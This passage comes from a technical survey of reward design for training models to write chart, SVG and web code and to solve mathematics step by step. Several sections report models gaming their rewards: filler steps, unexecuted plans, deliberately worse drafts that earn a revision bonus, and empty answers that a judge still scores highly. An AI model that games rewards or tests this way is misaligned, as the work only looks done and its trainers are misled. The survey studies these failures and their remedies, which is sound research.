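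In a group of only these two programs, the textual reward gives the cluttered chart an advantage of 1 and the clean one −1, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap. Training then makes every token of the cluttered program more likely, including the font size that ruined it. Averaging the textual reward with the judge's points doesn't help, since both score the cluttered chart higher. Legibility counts for only a tenth of the sum, even though the qualities that make up the rest are of little use in a chart that is hard to read.

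A real judge would probably also deduct points for text it can't read, so the middle row is a worst case. The top row is realistic, since *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a chart with overlapping text that earns a perfect rule-based score of 1. The scorer runs the program and intercepts its drawing calls to Matplotlib, the Python plotting library, to record what is drawn. It then compares chart type, layout, text and colour with the reference and averages the four results. The position of the text doesn't affect the score.

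Tang and colleagues tested how much a judge helps by training the same model with different mixtures of these rules and a judge that uses the same six headings as in MSRL. The rules and the judge together make up nine tenths of the reward's weight, and the remaining tenth is for correct formatting of the answer.

| Weight of rules | Weight of judge | Low-level score | High-level score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
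| 0.9 | 0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Leaving out either scorer lowers the score that resembles it by five or six points, but giving that scorer even a small weight is enough to get nearly the full benefit. GRPO's normalisation probably explains this. Once all eight programs in a group reproduce the text and colours, their rule scores tie, and the judge's grades alone determine the advantages, however small the judge's weight.

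The result in the bottom row conflicts with the MSRL experiments, where training with the judge alone did slightly better on the low-level score than training with rules. Both studies used Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, but their rules differ. Tang and colleagues used ChartMimic's own low-level metrics as their rule-based reward, so they trained the model on what the low-level score measures. ChartMimic is therefore a poor test of whether rules make better charts in general.

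### Structure before details

If a reward simply adds up the component scores, a pie chart can earn points for having the same labels as the bar chart it should have copied. *Chart Specification* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by first checking the chart type, the number of panels and their arrangement. If any of these is wrong, the scorer skips the detailed comparison of coordinate system, axis ranges, series names and data values, and gives zero for that part of the reward.

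They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 3,000 charts, without supervised fine-tuning. The table's last column is the text-match score on Plot2Code, another chart benchmark.

| Reward | ChartMimic: programs that run (%) | ChartMimic: low-level score | Plot2Code: text match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 69.2 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| Format and successful execution only | 97.3 | 61.2 | 36.8 |
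| All component scores, no gate | 86.7 | 73.6 | 43.3 |
| All component scores, with gate | 90.2 | 78.4 | 50.3 |

When the reward covered only format and execution, almost every program ran, but the charts reproduced less of the target's text than before training.

The last two rows use the same component scores, so the difference comes from how the scorer combines them. The low-level gain of 4.8 points looks reliable. The gain in text match is less certain because that score is sensitive to other settings. Sampling 8 or 32 programs per chart instead of 16 lowered the text-match score by 8 and 6 points, respectively, while the low-level score moved by at most 1.5.

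These scores aren't comparable with those in other papers. The same untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets a low-level score of 52.1 here, 44.6 in the tests by Ma and colleagues and 56.2 in those by Tang and colleagues.

A gate also has a drawback. If every program in a group gets the chart type wrong, none of them receives any reward for its details, so the model can't learn from the ones with better details. This matters most for a model that rarely gets the structure right.

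### Rewards for drawing more, and for drawing less

Some component scores rise when the model simply writes more. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, trained one model, UniCoder, to reproduce charts, SVG images and web pages. A small language model reads the generated code and lists attributes such as text labels and colours. The attribute reward is

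$$R_{\text{attr}} = \frac{\text{number of generated attributes that appear in the reference}}{\text{number of attributes in the reference}}.$$

If the reference uses four colours, a program that uses those four and twenty others still scores 1, because the formula doesn't penalise extras. The extractor also reads only the code, so a label hidden behind a rectangle can count as much as a visible one. Zheng and colleagues don't report that their model exploited either gap. Their reward also includes the CLIP similarity between the rendering and the target, which may discourage the most extreme cases.

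A reward made of deductions has the opposite bias, so GVR-Coder combines its deductions for layout defects with a comparison of shape counts. Tang and colleagues avoid both biases for text and chart type with the F1 score, which falls when the program omits something or adds something that doesn't belong.

They ran into a different problem with a bonus meant to encourage useful revisions. Their model writes a draft, receives its rendering and then writes a revision. They added 0.1 to the reward whenever the revision scored higher than the draft, and the model learned to write worse drafts. With the bonus, the share of charts that improved on revision rose from 3.4% to 87.5%, but the low-level score of the drafts fell from 81.8 to 66.7. The revisions scored 84.3, hardly better than the 83.9 they scored without the bonus.

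The bonus rewards improvement over the draft but doesn't penalize a low-scoring draft. When the draft's own score also counted, at half weight, draft scores recovered to 85.0, but the model submitted the same code twice in 56% of cases. It worked better to drop the bonus and begin with a training stage in which all eight revisions start from the same draft. In that stage, a bad draft can't give one revision an advantage over the others, and training doesn't reinforce the draft.

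### Checklists for drawings without a reference

A user who asks for an icon in words provides no target image, and there are many good ways to draw it. *RULER* handles this by writing a checklist for each instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 first produces one example drawing and then describes six criteria that other drawings should meet:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| The concept is recognisable without written labels | 5 |
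| The main components and distinctive details are present | 5 |
| Shapes and outlines look refined | 5 |
| The composition is balanced | 4 |
| The drawing looks clean and finished | 5 |
| The style is coherent and interesting | 5 |

The headings and weights stay the same for every instruction, but the descriptions and grading guides change. For a picture of an eye, for example, the second criterion might mention eyelashes. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, grades each criterion from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average

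$$R = \frac{5s_1 + 5s_2 + 5s_3 + 4s_4 + 5s_5 + 5s_6}{29},$$

where $s_1$ to $s_6$ are the grades in the order of the table. Failing a criterion of weight 5 completely costs 5/29, or about 0.17.

To test the checklists, the researchers had the judge grade the example drawings too, and discarded any checklist whose own example scored below 0.9. This left 30,737 instructions. Writing the checklists cost about $2,000, or less than seven cents each.

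To test whether checklists agree with people, ten annotators graded 900 drawings from 0 to 100. Three models had made the drawings from the same 300 instructions. The checklist score had a correlation of 0.79 with the human grades, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.61 for an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive an image looks, and 0.55 for CLIP.

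This is good evidence against CLIP and aesthetic scores, but weaker evidence for the reward used in training. The test used GPT-5-mini with one general checklist, whereas training uses a smaller judge with a checklist for each instruction. The three models differ a lot in ability, while GRPO requires ranking eight drawings by the same model, which is probably harder. The test also didn't include a judge without a checklist, so some of the advantage may come from using a modern vision-language model rather than from the checklist.

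Training on a weighted combination of the older scores (CLIP, the aesthetic score and a predictor of human preferences) raised the aesthetic score for icons from 4.4 to 6.2 but lowered CLIP from 0.266 to 0.232. The human-preference score barely changed. The model covered its icons in overlapping strokes and repeated ornaments, and the average program grew from about 300 tokens to 6,300. Combining the scores did little to prevent this, presumably because the large gain in the aesthetic score outweighed the loss in CLIP.

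With the checklist reward, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.432 to 0.693 on illustrations and from 0.395 to 0.683 on icons, about level with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Over five sampling runs, the averages were 0.692 and 0.662. The judge for these scores, GPT-5-mini, was different from the one used in training but graded the drawings under the same six headings, so the results mostly show that the model improved on the criteria it was trained on.

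A blind comparison by people is more convincing. On 150 instructions, raters preferred the trained model's drawing 122 times and the original model's 14 times, with 14 ties. The trained model also beat Qwen3-32B by 84 to 43, but it beat VectorFusion by only 73 to 64. VectorFusion spends more than an hour optimising each drawing. A single rater judged each pair, but the improvement over the original model is too large to be chance. The code also grew longer, from about 400 to 2,000 tokens for illustrations, and no criterion in the checklist discourages that.

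The researchers then removed the criteria in pairs. On illustrations, the score fell to 0.580 without shape and composition, to 0.599 without finish and style, and to 0.623 without the two content criteria. Some drop was expected each time because the test covers all six criteria. Removing the content criteria lowered the score least, plausibly because the original model's drawings already had the right content and mainly needed better execution.

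A stricter checklist did worse than any of these, at 0.536. Its five criteria about structure and detail had a total weight of 24, and its deduction for readable text that reveals the subject had a weight of 2. Despite the deduction, the model wrote more and more words into its drawings.

The weights may explain this. The full deduction lowers the reward by 2/24, or 0.083. One criterion, with a weight of 5, measures whether a viewer can understand what the drawing means, and a written word helps with that. If adding the word "bicycle" raises that grade from 0.3 to 0.8, the reward rises by 5 × 0.5/24, or 0.104, so the model still gains 0.021 after the deduction. In the standard checklist, the corresponding criterion requires the concept to be recognisable without text, so writing the word shouldn't raise the grade.

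### Matching the elements of a web page

Web pages allow a finer comparison, because the browser can report the position and style of every visible element. *WebRenderBench* (Lai, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that pairs each element of the generated page with its counterpart in the target, matching them by text, or by position and size if they have no text. The reward then grades each pair for position and for style, such as colour and font size, and checks whether the two elements line up with the same number of other elements on their own pages. Position has a weight of 0.6, and alignment and style have weights of 0.2 each.

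They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 pages with the combined reward. On the simplest test pages, its position score rose from 13.1 to 33.6 out of 100 and its style score from 37.1 to 52.2. Training on style alone raised the style score only to 45.1, even though style made up just a fifth of the combined reward. Training with the position score can help raise the style score because only matched elements can earn points for style. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it roughly doubled the share of elements that had a match, from under a quarter.

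The gains shrink on complicated pages, where the position score rose only from 1.8 to 2.4. They also shrink when the test doesn't resemble the reward. On a benchmark that scores pages by asking a judge model questions about them, the 7B model went from 75.9 to 76.5. Lai and colleagues didn't train a model with a whole-image reward, so their results don't show whether matching elements works better.

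### Does grading the parts beat grading the whole?

Zheng and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In their examples, a chart with wrong axis labels still has a CLIP similarity of 0.91 to its target, and a web page with wrong prices has a similarity of 0.94. They trained their model once with CLIP as the only measure of quality and once with the attribute reward added. In this table, UniSVG is a benchmark for SVG images and Design2Code is a benchmark for web pages.

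| Measure | CLIP only | CLIP and attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChartMimic, low-level score | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| ChartMimic, high-level score | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| UniSVG, overall score | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Design2Code, position | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| Design2Code, colour | 0.870 | 0.908 |
| Design2Code, CLIP similarity | 0.915 | 0.922 |

The attribute reward clearly helped, though CLIP similarity barely rose. But the attributes come from the reference code, so this reward gives the scorer information that CLIP misses. That information may explain more of the gain than splitting the score into parts does. The large improvement in position is also odd, since the published extraction prompt covers only text and colours.

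Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for charts. When the visual reward was the similarity of image features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, the low-level score was 75.5 and the high-level score was 79.8. When the reward came from the judge's six-part marking scheme, the scores were 77.8 and 81.9. Again the two rewards differ in more than one way, because the judge is a far more capable model than DINOv2 and its marking scheme follows ChartMimic's.

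The experiments in *RULER* all use the same judge model. In one version of the reward, the judge used a general checklist for all instructions and, according to the published prompt, gave a single overall grade after considering its six headings. Training with this reward gave 0.660 on illustrations and 0.591 on icons, compared with 0.693 and 0.683 for separate grades on criteria written for each instruction. The single grade with a checklist therefore achieved nearly 90% of the improvement on illustrations and about two thirds of it on icons. The two rewards differ in both separate grading and tailored criteria, so either could account for the rest. The exact gaps are also uncertain because single runs can be misleading. Qwen3-32B scored 0.681 on icons in one run but averaged 0.566 over five.

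When credit is uniform, grading components seems to help mainly by producing a better total score. It is useful when the whole-image measure misses something important, such as a wrong price, and much less so when a capable judge already detects it. How the grades are combined can matter as much as the grades themselves, as the gate for chart structure showed.

The scorer from Lai and colleagues already grades every matched button and heading before adding up the grades. Using those grades for credit assignment would require linking each element to the code that drew it.

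## Step scores from a learned judge: the experience in mathematical reasoning

Researchers have trained language models on step-by-step scores for longer in mathematics than in any other field. A solution divides into steps fairly naturally, and a program can check the final answer, so researchers can easily notice when the step scores rise but the answers don't improve. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a judge model that estimates whether each step is correct.

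Most of the early successes used the step judge for ranking: a model writes many solutions to a problem, and the one the judge scores highest becomes the answer. A mistaken score leads to at most one bad choice. When the scores are used for training instead, the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever the judge overrates, so a small mistake can distort the whole run.

### Ranking solutions and learning from them

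In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. They trained a step judge on these labels, and an outcome judge on whether solutions reached the right answer. A 70-billion-parameter model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The solutions selected with the step judge had wrong final answers 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.8% for those selected with the outcome judge.

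They also used the judges for training. The model proposed 96 versions of each next step, the step judge picked one, and the model learned to imitate the solutions built this way. When a judge also chose among 96 solutions at test time, the model trained with the step judge got 12.9% of answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the outcome judge. The step labels therefore did not improve final answers. The outcome judge may have learned to check steps without being given step labels, since its predictions agreed with those labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

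Nothing in this procedure added step scores together. The judge only compared alternative next steps, so a longer solution earned nothing extra.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) gave stronger evidence for step labels, again using judges to rank solutions. Each judge chose one of 500 solutions to each problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Judges trained on steps beat judges trained on outcomes at every amount of training data. The best step judge learned from 800,000 human labels, and the solutions it chose were correct for 78% of a representative sample of MATH. Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

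*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels steps without human annotators. A model writes eight continuations from each step of a solution, and the step counts as good if at least one reaches the right answer. The resulting judge worked well for ranking solutions and improved training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses an extra network to predict future reward. PPO with step scores raised the MATH accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with a learned outcome judge.

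This is evidence that step scores can help in training, but the baseline was weak because it used a model's estimate of whether the final answer was right instead of checking the answer. The sequences were also limited to 512 tokens, which probably left little room for the padding that appeared in later experiments.

### Paying for every step

When training adds up the step scores, a model can increase its reward by writing more steps. Three steps scored 0.8 each give a total of 2.4. If the model splits the same work into six steps and each still scores 0.8, the total is 4.8, although the solution is no better.

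Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw a model learn this during training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, rewarding it for a correct final answer and, in some runs, also for the judge's score on each step. They labelled the judge's training data using sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
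| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and learned outcome judge | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and sum of step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2 |
| Correct answer and step scores, with both remedies described below | 31.4 |

The second and third rows suggest that a learned outcome judge adds nothing when a program can check the answer. The fourth is much worse than no training. One solution from that training run was supposed to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps were only single words and an emoji, and even "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The total was 146.42. In the main experiments a correct answer was worth 5, so 39 steps like "Step nothing" would have earned as much reward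 as solving the problem.

The obvious fixes don't work well. With a fixed penalty per step, the model still gains by adding filler whenever a filler step scores more than the penalty. Dividing the total by the number of steps stops the model from gaining by splitting steps, but the model can still raise its average by repeating a sentence that scores well. Gao and colleagues tested this with artificial solutions and found that, under both rules, a solution with its last sentence repeated enough times scored higher than the original.

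Their own remedies are called Clip and Delta. Clip turns the score $s_k$ of step $k$ into

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and poor ones lose something, so extra steps can't raise the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution of $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1,\\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K.\end{cases}$$

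If four steps have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, Delta gives them rewards of 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. All four rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the last three add up to 0.6, the second step's score. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so under Delta each step before the last receives credit equal to its own score, and later padding adds nothing.

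A measure of progress instead subtracts the earlier value from the later one, as in potential-based shaping. If the estimated chance of reaching the right answer rises from 0.2 before the first step to 0.8 after the last, the rewards add up to 0.6 whether the model takes three steps or six.

Clip and Delta together prevented the collapse, but training with the step judge was then only slightly better than checking answers alone. Across six models, accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the model always wrote its most probable next token, and rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points with random sampling.

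The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step, for its reasoning model R1 and decided they weren't worth the trouble. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists them among the attempts that failed. According to the report, steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned judge is also open to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computing and complicates the process. The report still describes such judges as useful for ranking.

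### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Researchers who rank solutions with a step judge often score each one by its weakest step, as *Math-Shepherd* does. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should do the same. Their method, PURE, assigns the worst step's score as the return for every step up to and including that one, and zero for every later step.

Suppose three steps score 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6. Under the usual sum, the return of a step is its own score plus all later ones, so the returns are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6. The faulty middle step ends up with a positive return because a good step follows it. Under PURE the returns are −0.4, −0.4 and 0. (The training code approximates the minimum by giving lower scores exponentially larger weights, so the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.)

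This table compares the rules on small examples. In the last column, the model adds three restatements that score 0.95 and leave the chance of success unchanged.

| Rule | Three steps scored 0.8 | Same work in six steps scored 0.8 | Three steps plus three restatements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.25 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
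| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Progress from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Clip can penalize a model for showing its work in more detail. With the last three rules, splitting the solution into more steps doesn't change the reward, as long as the scores stay the same.

Cheng and colleagues trained their judge on the labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score and no checked answers, it averaged 49.3%. Training with every answer checked and no judge gave 48.3%. Combining the minimum with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%.

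That last figure, a five-point lead over checking every answer, overstates the benefit because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems. The lead averages 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. The gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points that two other models got from the combination are more convincing. The runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems, though this count leaves out the computation needed to run the judge.

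The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Cheng and colleagues describe three forms:

- With the sum, the model wrote plans and never carried them out. Asked to compute a trigonometric expression, it listed seven sensible steps, such as converting one function into another, without substituting a number. Planning steps scored well, and attempts at the calculation risked a low score.
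- In another version, the method compared each step with the average step reward in the other solutions. When two solutions had the same total, this penalised the one with more steps. The training code recognised a new step by a blank line, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put the entire solution into one step.
- In the runs that relied on the judge alone, the model eventually answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at step 270, even with the minimum.

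The blank-line trick is the opposite of padding, and it would transfer easily to drawings. If the reward penalised the number of elements, a model could merge many shapes into a single path.

"Happy Birthday" scored well because it contains no mathematical error and the judge scores each step using only the text up to that point. The score therefore could not reflect the fact that nothing followed the greeting. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to stop this.

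Even checking the answers was not a complete safeguard. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, another model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. When they treated such solutions as wrong, the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

### High scores for empty answers

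In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence of how far a step judge can mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, using only a judge's score as the reward. They tried two public judges, and neither run added up the step scores.

The Skywork judge estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 as the solutions became elaborate, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model solve new problems, then had another model reword its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain.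 The other 57% remained, but with so few correct answers it is hardly a sign of sound reasoning.

The other judge, from the Qwen team, looks for the first mistake, so the reward was the lowest score given to any step in the solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

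The experiment was a harsh test because a model this small can solve almost no AIME problems. Training had little room to improve the model's reasoning, and there was no reward for correct answers to discourage it from exploiting the judge. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a judge's weak points without any deliberate attack, but not how often this would happen with a stronger model or easier problems. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models trained directly on a judge's scores can exploit its systematic flaws.

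Giving the judge a small role helps. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also trained on AIME problems, with Claude Sonnet 4 grading each step as correct, incorrect or uncertain. A correct final answer added 3.0 to the reward of every token, while a step grade could add or subtract at most 0.5, so it couldn't outweigh the answer. Steps after the first mistake got no step reward. The method averaged token rewards instead of adding them up, so length alone didn't raise a solution's reward. The success rate within a fixed number of attempts was up to 8.1 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, in half as many training steps.

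### Steps that a program can check

A program can also replace the judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is right and can be gamed, with a programmatic check, which tests a stated condition.

Formal proofs allow such checks. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used Lean's error messages to score each tactic. If the whole proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1.

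The method subtracts the group's success rate from these scores. If a quarter of the proofs in a group succeed, a tactic in a successful proof gets 0.75, a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.30, and a faulty one gets −0.35. The method adds this number to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof, but only on the tactic's first token.

Sound tactics in a failed proof therefore still get a negative number. Otherwise, a model could collect rewards for valid tactics that don't advance the proof, because Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid but not that it is useful. The average proof length stayed stable during training.

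Kim and Yun trained an existing Lean prover, STP-Lean, with each kind of reward alone and with both together. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved within 64 attempts on two benchmarks.

| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

Even with a checker that can't be fooled, tactic scores alone did not help. Combined with the result of the whole proof, they added 1.3 points on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. For a second prover, the gains over ordinary GRPO were 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. Where the scores were applied mattered about as much as whether they were used at all. When every token of a tactic received the score instead of only the first, performance on MiniF2F fell back to 57.8. Kim and Yun's explanation is that the first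 token names the tactic and so determines the strategy of the step.

### Measuring progress, and what theory says about outcomes

Correctness may be the wrong thing to score, because a step can be correct but useless, like a restatement of the problem, or contain an error that the model would soon repair. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance for a second model, the prover, which takes over the solution from that point. The prover must differ from the model being trained, and can even be weaker. A very strong prover would succeed after almost any step and a very weak one after none, so neither would separate good steps from bad ones.

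They trained a network to predict this progress and used its predictions as an extra reward. Compared with training on a learned outcome judge, accuracy rose by more than 6 percentage points, and the model needed one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples. This is the strongest result in favour of learned step scores, and it comes from a reward that doesn't increase when the model splits or restates steps. As with *Math-Shepherd*, though, the baseline was a learned judge.

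A theoretical result makes the need for step scores less obvious. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from the total reward of each attempt with learning from the reward of every step. They prove that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from totals requires at most polynomially more data as the number of steps grows, even though the number of possible step sequences grows exponentially.

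A polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 50-step solution would need 2,500 times as much data. The theorem also concerns what a suitable algorithm could learn, and GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, may do much worse. So the result doesn't contradict experiments in which step rewards speed up training. It suggests that a large gap between training with step rewards and training with outcome rewards comes from a weakness of the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

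Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal step reward. The advantage is how much better a step is than what the policy would do on average from the same point. This is close to the progress that Setlur and colleagues measure.

### Two causes of failure

A perfect judge would have prevented only some of these failures. When step scores are summed, splitting one correct step into two correct steps doubles the reward, even if every score is accurate. The unfinished trigonometry plan was also a list of reasonable steps, and summing their scores rewarded the model for stopping there. Such failures come from the rule for combining scores, and a better rule fixes them without retraining the judge.

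The judge was at fault when "Happy Birthday" and "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." earned high scores, because both were scored by the minimum, which doesn't reward length. Correcting such errors takes a more accurate judge or a regular check of the final answer. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the model padded its solutions both because the judge gave "Step nothing" a positive score and because summing the step scores let the model collect that score repeatedly.

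Rewarding each step by the change in a progress measure limits the damage from a bad judge but doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the estimated chance of success jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 when a solution includes the words "the result follows", the model can still earn a reward of 0.6 by writing them, though it can't earn the same 0.6 again without first losing it.

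## Scoring an SVG element by removing it

*Structural Evaluation Metrics for SVG Generation via Leave-One-Out Analysis* (Zhu, Deganutti and colleagues, 2026) scores every element of an SVG program by what it contributes to the image. It measures this by deleting the element, rendering the image again and comparing the two versions.

Their method renders the complete program once, and then once more for each element with only that element missing. The score of element $e_i$ is

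$$\Delta(e_i) = S(\text{SVG}) - S(\text{SVG} \setminus \{e_i\}),$$

where $S$ is the similarity between the rendering and a reference image. Zhu and colleagues measure similarity with CLIP, which here compares two images instead of an image and a text. The remaining elements keep their order, so they still cover one another as before. An element counts as helpful if its score is above 0.005, harmful if it is below −0.005, and neutral otherwise.

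Take rollout D from the sky–sun–house example, which has its sun on the wrong side. With invented similarities, and 0.80 for the complete picture, the scores might look like this:

| Element removed | Similarity without it | Score | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky | 0.45 | 0.35 | Helpful |
| Misplaced sun | 0.82 | −0.02 | Harmful |
| House | 0.60 | 0.20 | Helpful |
| Label | 0.797 | 0.003 | Neutral |

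The label is correct but too small to change the score noticeably. Whether the sun scores below zero depends on the measure. With pixel error it would, because a misplaced sun causes errors both where it is and where it should be, and deleting it removes the errors where it is. CLIP is more sensitive to content than to exact position, so it may well rate a picture with the sun on the wrong side above one with no sun.

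Many SVG files pack several shapes into one `<path>` element, using the command `M` to start each one, so deleting the element deletes all of them. Zhu and colleagues split such paths at each `M`, which raised the median number of scorable units per drawing from 2 to 9. Splitting can change the picture, though. For example, a ring is often one path with an outer and an inner outline, and splitting it produces two solid discs.

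### Where an element is visible

The same renderings also give each element a footprint, which is the difference at every pixel between the picture with the element and the picture without it:

$$M_i(x,y) = \big|\,I(\text{SVG})(x,y) - I(\text{SVG} \setminus \{e_i\})(x,y)\,\big|$$

The sky's footprint leaves out the area behind the house, because deleting the sky changes nothing there.

To connect footprints with meaning, a vision-language model lists the concepts in the picture, such as "red flower head" and "green stem", and two other networks mark where each concept appears. The overlap between footprints and these regions gives four measures of how well the code is organised:

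- Purity is high when each element belongs to a single concept.
- Coverage is the share of concepts that have at least one element mainly devoted to them.
- Compactness is high when a few elements make up most of a concept.
- Locality is high when a concept's elements stand close together in the code.

Zhu and colleagues checked the measures against more than 19,000 automatic edits, such as recolouring or moving everything that belongs to one concept. They recorded how much of each change fell on the intended concept and how much fell on others. In complex drawings by Claude 4.5 Opus, 80% of the change fell on the intended concept, and purity was 0.70. In the original design files, 56% did and purity was 0.60, because those files had merged separate concepts into compound paths.

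The link between purity and easy editing is weaker than that comparison suggests. On simple drawings, VTracer, a program that converts images to SVG by fixed rules, had the highest purity of the five systems but the least accurate edits. Both the measures and the test also use the marked regions, so a mistake in the regions affects both. Purity would also make a poor reward because it is an average over visible elements, so a model could raise it by scattering small dots inside one concept.

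### Finding planted faults

To test the removal scores themselves, Zhu and colleagues planted three faults in each clean drawing in a set. The faults were random shapes, stray paths and shifted copies of existing elements. Six methods then each flagged exactly three elements per drawing as faults. Because the number of flagged elements equals the number of faults, the F1 score is the fraction of faults found.

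Removal scores reached an F1 of at least 0.87, while the next-best methods reached at most 0.68. One of these used CLIP to score each element in isolation, and another measured the change in similarity as elements were added in drawing order. Deleting the elements with the worst removal scores also brought the pictures closer to their targets, which none of the other methods achieved.

Scoring elements in drawing order probably does worse because it compares unfinished pictures with the target. A dark background, for example, may look less like the target than an empty canvas does, so it gets a low score even if the finished picture depends on it.

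The test suits removal scores unusually well because the target is a picture of the clean drawing, so deleting a planted fault brings the picture closer to a perfect match. Deleting a model's own faults seldom does this. If a model draws a crooked house, deleting the house usually makes the picture worse, so the crooked house counts as helpful. The number of faults is also unknown during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their faults are synthetic and that CLIP is an imperfect measure of quality.

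They also point out that scoring a drawing with $N$ elements takes $N+1$ renderings, which can take minutes when there are hundreds of subpaths. RLRF, the whole-image method for SVG, scores 2,048 programs at each training step. If each had 27 elements, the average for Claude's complex drawings, removal scores would require about 57,000 renderings per step. Scoring in drawing order requires about as many, but the renderer can keep the canvas and add one shape at a time.

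Zhu and colleagues suggest using removal scores as rewards in reinforcement learning but don't test this. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Difference rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same subtraction for teams of agents. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to reward each member of a team that shares one goal. If $G$ is the team's reward, $u$ the actions of all its members and $u_{-i}$ the actions of everyone except agent $i$, the difference reward is

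$$D_i = G(u) - G(u_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls one version of this the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

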